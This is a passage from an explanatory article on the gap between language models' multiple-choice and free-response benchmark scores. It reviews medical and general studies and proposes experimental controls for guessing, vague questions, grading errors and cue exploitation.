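The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, is unlikely to be the main cause of these gaps. A veterinarian the researchers hired to check 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. But Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't remove questions that are unclear without their options, and these could account for a good part of the 25-point gap.

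They also report that larger models led smaller ones from the same developer by 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 without, and conclude that multiple choice understates the gap. It does, but guessing is enough to explain why. Correcting for guessing divides any difference between two scores by 0.75, which turns 10.1 points into 13.5.

The two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, lost the most. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the answer options, but the evidence is mixed. On MedBullets, one of the three benchmarks, MedGemma 4B lost about as much as the average model. On the 2024 open-ended version of MedQA, the medical Aloe-Beta models dropped relatively little.

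None of these results shows how much harder the questions are for people without the options. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) gave both versions of a set of medical questions to three models and to human test-takers. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B lost an average of 39.43 points without the options, while the people lost 22.29, more than half as much. The human drop isn't a pure measure of difficulty, because people also guess and use cues, and the size of either drop depends on how much the test-taker knows.

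Singh and colleagues also gradually hid the text of the questions. With the whole question hidden, the models still scored 6.70 points above chance on average when they were given answer options, and close to zero when they had to write an answer. Cues that work without the question could explain at most about 7 of the 39 points. This test can't detect other cues, such as an option that repeats a word from the question.

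The gap can also shrink over time. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* tested GPT-4 twice on 191 practice questions for the British medical licensing exam. Its score with options rose from 88% to 94%, and its score without them rose from 68% to 82%. The gap fell from 20 points to 12, partly because the score with options had little room to rise. In the first round, the gap was 26 points on questions that required several steps of reasoning and 17 points on the others, as we would expect if options help a model catch mistakes along the way.

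### Designs that separate the causes

Each of the other explanations for the gap calls for a different control:

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Blind guessing | Correct the multiple-choice score, or add expected lucky guesses to the free-response score |
| Recognition is easier than recall | Give people both versions |
| Vague questions | Keep only questions with a single clear answer, or start from questions written for free response |
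| Checking a calculation | Have the model finish reasoning before it sees the options |
| Grading errors | Compare the grader with people, or use answers that a program can check |

*Beyond Multiple Choice (2025)* adds five distractors to each question in SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. It then compares models' scores on this version with the score expected from free-response accuracy plus lucky guesses. For example, a model that can write 40% of the answers should get 40 + 60/6 = 50% with six options. Anything above that comes from using the options. Vague questions can't explain the excess, because SimpleQA's questions were written to be answered without options.

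These controls shrink the gap, but some of what remains may still come from legitimately eliminating distractors. To isolate test-wiseness, an evaluator could rewrite only the distractors, making them as long and as carefully worded as the right answer but no more plausible than before to someone who knows the subject. The free-response score can't change, because the model doesn't see the distractors in that version. A fall in the multiple-choice score would be good evidence that the model had relied on wording.

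Making the distractors harder doesn't stop models from using the options alone to find answers. Raman and colleagues found that most models gained less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but two Mistral models gained more. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, a Qwen3-4B model trained on the options alone reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. The researchers suspect that distractors written by language models make the right answer easier to spot.

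### Where models learned to use the options

Even a perfectly measured gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores shows only how much a model gains from seeing the options, not how it learned to use them. Reasoning models gained the most in the tests by Raman and colleagues. Training in long reasoning, rather than quiz pages, may have taught these models to check and eliminate options, although that training may also have included multiple-choice questions.

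A leaked answer can raise both the multiple-choice and free-response scores and leave the gap between them unchanged or even smaller, so a small gap does not rule out contamination.

Liu and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of exam-format text on the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores by training on different question formats. Before fine-tuning, GLM4-9B scored 47.7% on multiple-choice questions and 26.6% on open-ended versions. Training on multiple-choice questions alone raised the multiple-choice score to 53.2% and left the open-ended score at 26.6%, so the gap grew by 5.5 points.

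This shows that practice with multiple-choice questions can widen the gap without improving a model's written answers. Better option binding would have had the same effect as test-wiseness, so the result doesn't show that the model became test-wise.
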